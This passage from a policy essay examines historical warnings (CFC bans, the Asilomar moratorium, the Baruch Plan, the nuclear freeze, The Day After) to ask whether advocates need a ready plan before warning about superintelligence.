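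Spray cans were the easiest place to start, because manufacturers could switch to pumps or other propellants, some of which were cheaper. Americans were buying 2.4 billion aerosol cans a year. In 1977, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that a ban would affect between a third and half of them, and said that most of the others already used different chemicals. Johnson Wax had already announced in 1975 that it would give up CFCs, and other large brands followed.

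The federal ban on fluorocarbon gases in aerosol products began in October 1978. Emissions of these gases from American aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). The Federal Register (1993) records that the ban eliminated nearly half of the country's CFC use.

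CFCs were much harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners than in aerosols. These machines needed a fluid that behaved like a CFC, and nobody was selling a good substitute. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, recount that chemists at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend its rules beyond aerosols, DuPont and other companies organized against it. DuPont then stopped paying for research on alternatives.

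Rowland kept asking for a ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* (1988) reports that industry and government panels rarely invited him after 1978, and that the president of an aerosol company had suggested the KGB was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs. Worldwide production fell briefly after the American ban, then began rising again.

This is some of the best historical evidence for the view that a plan has to come first. The same scientist gave much the same warning about the same chemicals, and it succeeded only where a cheap substitute existed. But by the time it failed, other things had changed too. Ronald Reagan's administration disliked regulation, and reports from the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 cut the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%, which gave politicians less reason to worry.

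### Whether the substitutes came before the treaty

In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s. Two years later, governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Historians still argue about whether governments signed because industry already had substitutes.

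Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that powerful governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had opposed controls and called the alternatives to CFCs nonexistent, too costly or unfeasible. Even after the treaty, DuPont officials said that replacements for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* (1988). DuPont promised that year to stop making CFCs anyway. The company thought that the consequences might include redesigning airtight buildings to let in a breeze if the replacements weren't ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

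Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, takes the opposite view, that technology made the policy possible. DuPont had chosen HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Pielke still thinks regulation and invention helped each other. He quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who wrote that without regulation there could be no substitutes, but that many people thought there could be no regulation "without the promise of substitutes".

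Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. Before 1987 there were few such patents, and the number was not growing. Dugoua compared the substitutes with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone and found that the treaty raised patenting by about 400%. A second method gave an increase of about 135%. The number of patents climbed gradually after the treaty was signed. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until governments acted, they would probably have rushed to patent them immediately.

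Companies did most of the work on CFC substitutes after the treaty, but chemists had known most of the molecules on paper for decades, and they knew that a good substitute would have a structure similar to a CFC. They still lacked a cheap way to make the new chemicals, evidence that the chemicals were safe, and equipment that could use them. By 1986, the industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years. Maxwell and Briscoe think this greatly strengthened the case for phasing out CFCs. Governments did not yet have a solution, but they had a believable forecast of one, which nobody can offer for aligning superintelligence.

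DuPont also had a financial reason to change sides. CFCs had become a low-profit product, and the company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. It couldn't create a market for them on its own, because customers would not pay more while the old chemicals were available. An international limit solved this problem and also kept European rivals from continuing to sell cheap CFCs.

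Public concern mattered less to the main ozone treaty than one might expect. Pielke cites an American poll from around the end of 1987 in which ozone ranked 14th among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents were seriously concerned about it. Public pressure had been important to the aerosol boycott, but governments signed the treaty while most voters were more worried about problems like contaminated tap water. Low public concern may therefore be less of an obstacle to action on AI than it seems, at least if companies stop resisting.

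The first treaty would not have fixed the problem. Scientists confirmed soon afterwards that CFCs had caused the ozone loss over Antarctica, and in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Dugoua describes this as a ratchet, in which a modest but binding limit made companies innovate, and cheaper alternatives then made a stricter limit possible.

The solution also differed from the one people had been waiting for. By 2017, only about 15% of the uses of ozone-destroying chemicals had switched to fluorinated substitutes, according to Andersen and colleagues. Most of the rest had moved to quite different technologies, continued with better containment of the chemicals, or ended. Electronics companies, for example, found they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or skip the cleaning altogether. Someone who had insisted on a perfect replacement for CFCs before acting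 would have waited for something most users never needed.

### A halt to gene splicing

By 1974, biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They had put frog DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some biologists worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people, though nobody had evidence that this would happen.

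Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published their warning in Science that July as a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumor viruses and ones that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The letter asked for the halt to last "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and until scientists had resolved some of the open questions.

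They demanded a halt before they had any safety rules to offer, and proposed an international meeting to work out the rules. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that many scientists protested but everyone observed the halt, which it calls the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

The meeting took place seven months later at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and about 150 scientists attended. They decided to match the precautions to the estimated risk, so an experiment that looked harmless needed only ordinary care, while one that looked dangerous needed a sealed laboratory. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This part of the plan depended on a strain that did not exist yet, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss needed more than a year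 to produce one. The Asilomar guidelines became the model for those of the National Institutes of Health, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*.

The 2023 letter asking AI companies to pause for six months had almost the same structure, and none of the leading companies paused. Berg had a much easier audience. He needed to persuade academic biologists, many of whom knew one another and depended on the same few funders. They also weren't giving up any sales. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says the new techniques had "as yet been no practical application". Berg asked them to postpone a few kinds of experiment rather than stop work on their main project.

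It is also unclear how much danger the halt averted. Researchers came to think that most gene splicing was safer than they had feared, and the National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules within a few years. James Watson later regretted signing the letter. The case is good evidence that people will act on a warning before they have a plan, but it might also make some scientists more reluctant to do so again.

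### A detailed plan for atomic energy

After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, governments already knew that atomic bombs were dangerous. They needed a plan to stop an arms race, and the United States wrote one quickly. In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee chaired by his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its expert advisers included David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They finished what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March.

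The advisers thought a treaty with inspectors would fail if countries kept running their own atomic industries, because much of the work needed for a power plant is also useful for making a bomb. They proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants, while countries did the safer work under license. This would make cheating easier to recognize, because any uranium mine run by a country would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what the uranium was for.

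Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. In December, ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

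Some historians blame the plan's failure on Baruch's changes, and others doubt that Joseph Stalin, who was already building a bomb, would have accepted any version. Either way, this is the clearest counterexample to the idea that advocates mainly need a good plan. The danger was obvious, and the most powerful country backed a detailed plan from some of the world's best experts, but it failed because neither side trusted the other enough to go first.

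Kokotajlo and his colleagues face the same difficulty with Plan A, in which chip inspectors would do some of what Lilienthal's authority was meant to do. They try to avoid it by having both countries accept monitoring at the same time, so that neither has to disarm first. This improves on Baruch's offer, but it still requires both governments to prefer a tie to a chance of winning.

A government may reject a plan and still find parts of it useful ten years later, as happened with the 1946 plan for nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but doesn't own the world's uranium.

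### The nuclear freeze

By 1980, the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and a long history of arms talks so complicated that few voters could follow them. Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed a simpler plan in which both countries would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and each would verify that the other had stopped.

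Forsberg's demand was easy to understand, and a town meeting could vote for it, even though it didn't explain how to get rid of existing weapons or how the two countries would settle their quarrels. In June 1982, as many as a million people gathered in New York to protest against the arms race. That autumn, voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that held statewide votes. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected the idea.

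National polls usually found that around 70% of Americans supported a nuclear freeze, but support dropped sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might gain an advantage. Support for bans on AI is also lower when people hear about a ban's possible downsides.

The two countries never froze their arsenals. American missiles began arriving in Western Europe in late 1983 despite enormous protests there. In 1984, Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Many people evidently agreed with the freeze but didn't let it decide their vote, much like the voters who think AI could cause extinction but don't rank it among their top two issues.

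The movement's influence on other policies is harder to judge. Reagan began talks on reducing long-range weapons in 1982 and started saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Congress limited deployment of the MX, a new long-range missile. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate an entire class of missiles, which went further than a freeze would have.

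The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the antinuclear movement much of the credit for these changes. Other historians give more to Gorbachev, or to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. The movement probably made it riskier for politicians to seem uninterested in arms control, but it is hard to say that any particular treaty depended on it.

The nuclear freeze movement may also have encouraged a policy that most of its members disliked. In March 1983, President Reagan announced a missile defense program, which some of his advisers saw as a way to answer public fear without accepting a freeze. Campaigners had convinced people there was a problem, and Reagan offered a different solution. AI companies could similarly tell a frightened public that the best protection against dangerous AI is more powerful AI in responsible hands.

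### A film without a remedy

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear attack destroys Kansas City and people in a nearby college town slowly die of radiation. The film proposes no solution, and ends with on-screen text hoping that nations will "find the means to avert the fateful day".

If frightening people without offering a remedy makes them turn away, this film should have had that effect. Researchers disagree about whether it changed people's views or behavior. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a study by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak as evidence that the film made nuclear war more salient and mobilized people. But William Adams of George Washington University, whose team polled Americans just before and after the broadcast, found hardly any change in opinions about nuclear policy.

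Both findings could be right, since a film can make people think about a danger more often without changing what they want the government to do. Most Americans already feared nuclear war and supported a freeze, so few people were left to persuade. Many people have never heard a serious account of how AI could cause extinction, so a film about AI might change more minds, but it would also have to explain much more than a film about a nuclear bomb.

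The broadcast was also an imperfect test of a warning without a remedy, because viewers who wanted something to support could easily find it. ABC followed the broadcast with an interview in which the secretary of state defended the government's policy, and then with a panel discussion. Peace groups organized meetings for viewers.

Reagan had watched the film at Camp David a few weeks earlier. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed", and concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. The peace groups saw the film as an argument for a freeze. When a warning offers no remedy, people seem to supply the one they already believe in, as Witte's model predicts.

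### What the cases have in common

The table divides the ozone story into three parts, because the available remedies changed so much between 1974 and 1990.

| Warning | Plan or remedy at the time | Did people do what the warners wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs in spray cans, 1974–78 | Cheap substitutes already on sale | Yes, in the United States and a few other countries |
| CFCs in other products, 1980–85 | Candidates that were too toxic or expensive | No |
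| CFCs in other products, 1986–90 | The same kinds of candidate, with a forecast of about five years | Yes, first with a partial cut and then with a phase-out |
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | No safety rules, only a demand for a pause and a meeting | Yes |
| Atomic weapons, 1946 | A detailed policy plan | No |
| Nuclear arms race, 1980–84 | A single demand | No, despite mass support, though it may have helped later agreements |
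| *The Day After*, 1983 | None | It made no specific demand, and opinions about policy hardly changed |

Berg's letter succeeded without a complete plan, so having one isn't always necessary. It isn't always enough either, since the Baruch Plan failed. The Montreal Protocol is an intermediate case because governments acted before companies had finished developing substitutes, but after there was good reason to expect them.

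Counting the rows would not give a reliable success rate for warnings without a plan, because counting the ozone story once instead of three times would change the result. These are also some of the best-known warnings of the twentieth century. Historians write far less about scientists who raised an alarm that everyone ignored, especially if the danger turned out to be imaginary. If most warnings without a plan are forgotten, the famous cases make such warnings look more successful than they are, though warnings with an excellent plan may be forgotten just as often.

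The cases suggest that it matters who has to act. Berg needed a few hundred biologists to postpone some experiments, and Molina and Rowland could start with shoppers willing to switch deodorants. Baruch and Forsberg both needed Soviet agreement, which neither a detailed plan nor a million protesters could secure. Kingdon's work suggests that timing matters too. The substitutes for CFCs were not much better in 1986 than in 1981, but the hole over Antarctica had opened what he called a policy window.

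### Where AI is different

Nuclear campaigners could point to two destroyed cities, and no AI system has done anything on that scale. The ozone negotiators had less evidence of harm. Benedick says that thirty years of measurements had not shown any significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and that most scientists thought the Antarctic hole was an anomaly. Governments still acted, which shows that they can do so before they have proof of global harm. But the Antarctic measurement was strange and frightening, and anyone could repeat it. The attack on Hugging Face also frightened people, but experts disagree much more about whether it was an early sign of a catastrophe.

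AI may also cause harm in ways that are hard to trace. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology, calls CFCs "serious, but not civilization-threatening" in *Which Future?* (2026), and thinks superintelligence could lead to much worse. He also expects many of its dangers to stay hidden for a long time and to result from general progress rather than any one company's actions. Chemists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere and work out which products it came from. It would be much harder to tell which company was responsible for a weapon that somebody designed using several AI models and a lot of published research.

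AI companies also have more to lose than DuPont did. DuPont could replace a product that made little profit with one that might make more. AI companies could sell specialized AI instead of superintelligence, but many already sell specialized AI, and they expect superintelligence to be worth far more. A limit on every company would at least protect each one from its rivals, as the Montreal Protocol did, but it wouldn't give them a new product to replace the one they gave up.

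The largest difference is in how developed the technical remedies are. In 1974, biologists already knew how to handle dangerous germs, and in 1986, chemists had a short list of molecules that might replace CFCs. Alignment researchers have many ideas but no comparable list, and Nielsen writes that "we're nowhere near having" a convincing program for making superintelligence safe. Advocates who want to build it safely can't honestly give the sort of five-year forecast that helped the ozone negotiators.

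People who want governments to prohibit superintelligence are in a position more like Baruch's or Forsberg's. They know the remedy, and their difficulty is getting rival countries to trust each other. The nuclear cases suggest that this is very hard, even when almost everyone believes in the danger.

Starting with a weak limit and tightening it later, as governments did for ozone, would also be riskier with AI. The 1987 limit on CFCs was too weak, but CFCs did their damage slowly, so governments had time to tighten it. A weak first limit on AI could still be useful if it gave companies a reason to invest in safer designs and gave inspectors some practice. But if it allowed someone to build a superintelligence that nobody could control, governments might not get the chance to tighten it.
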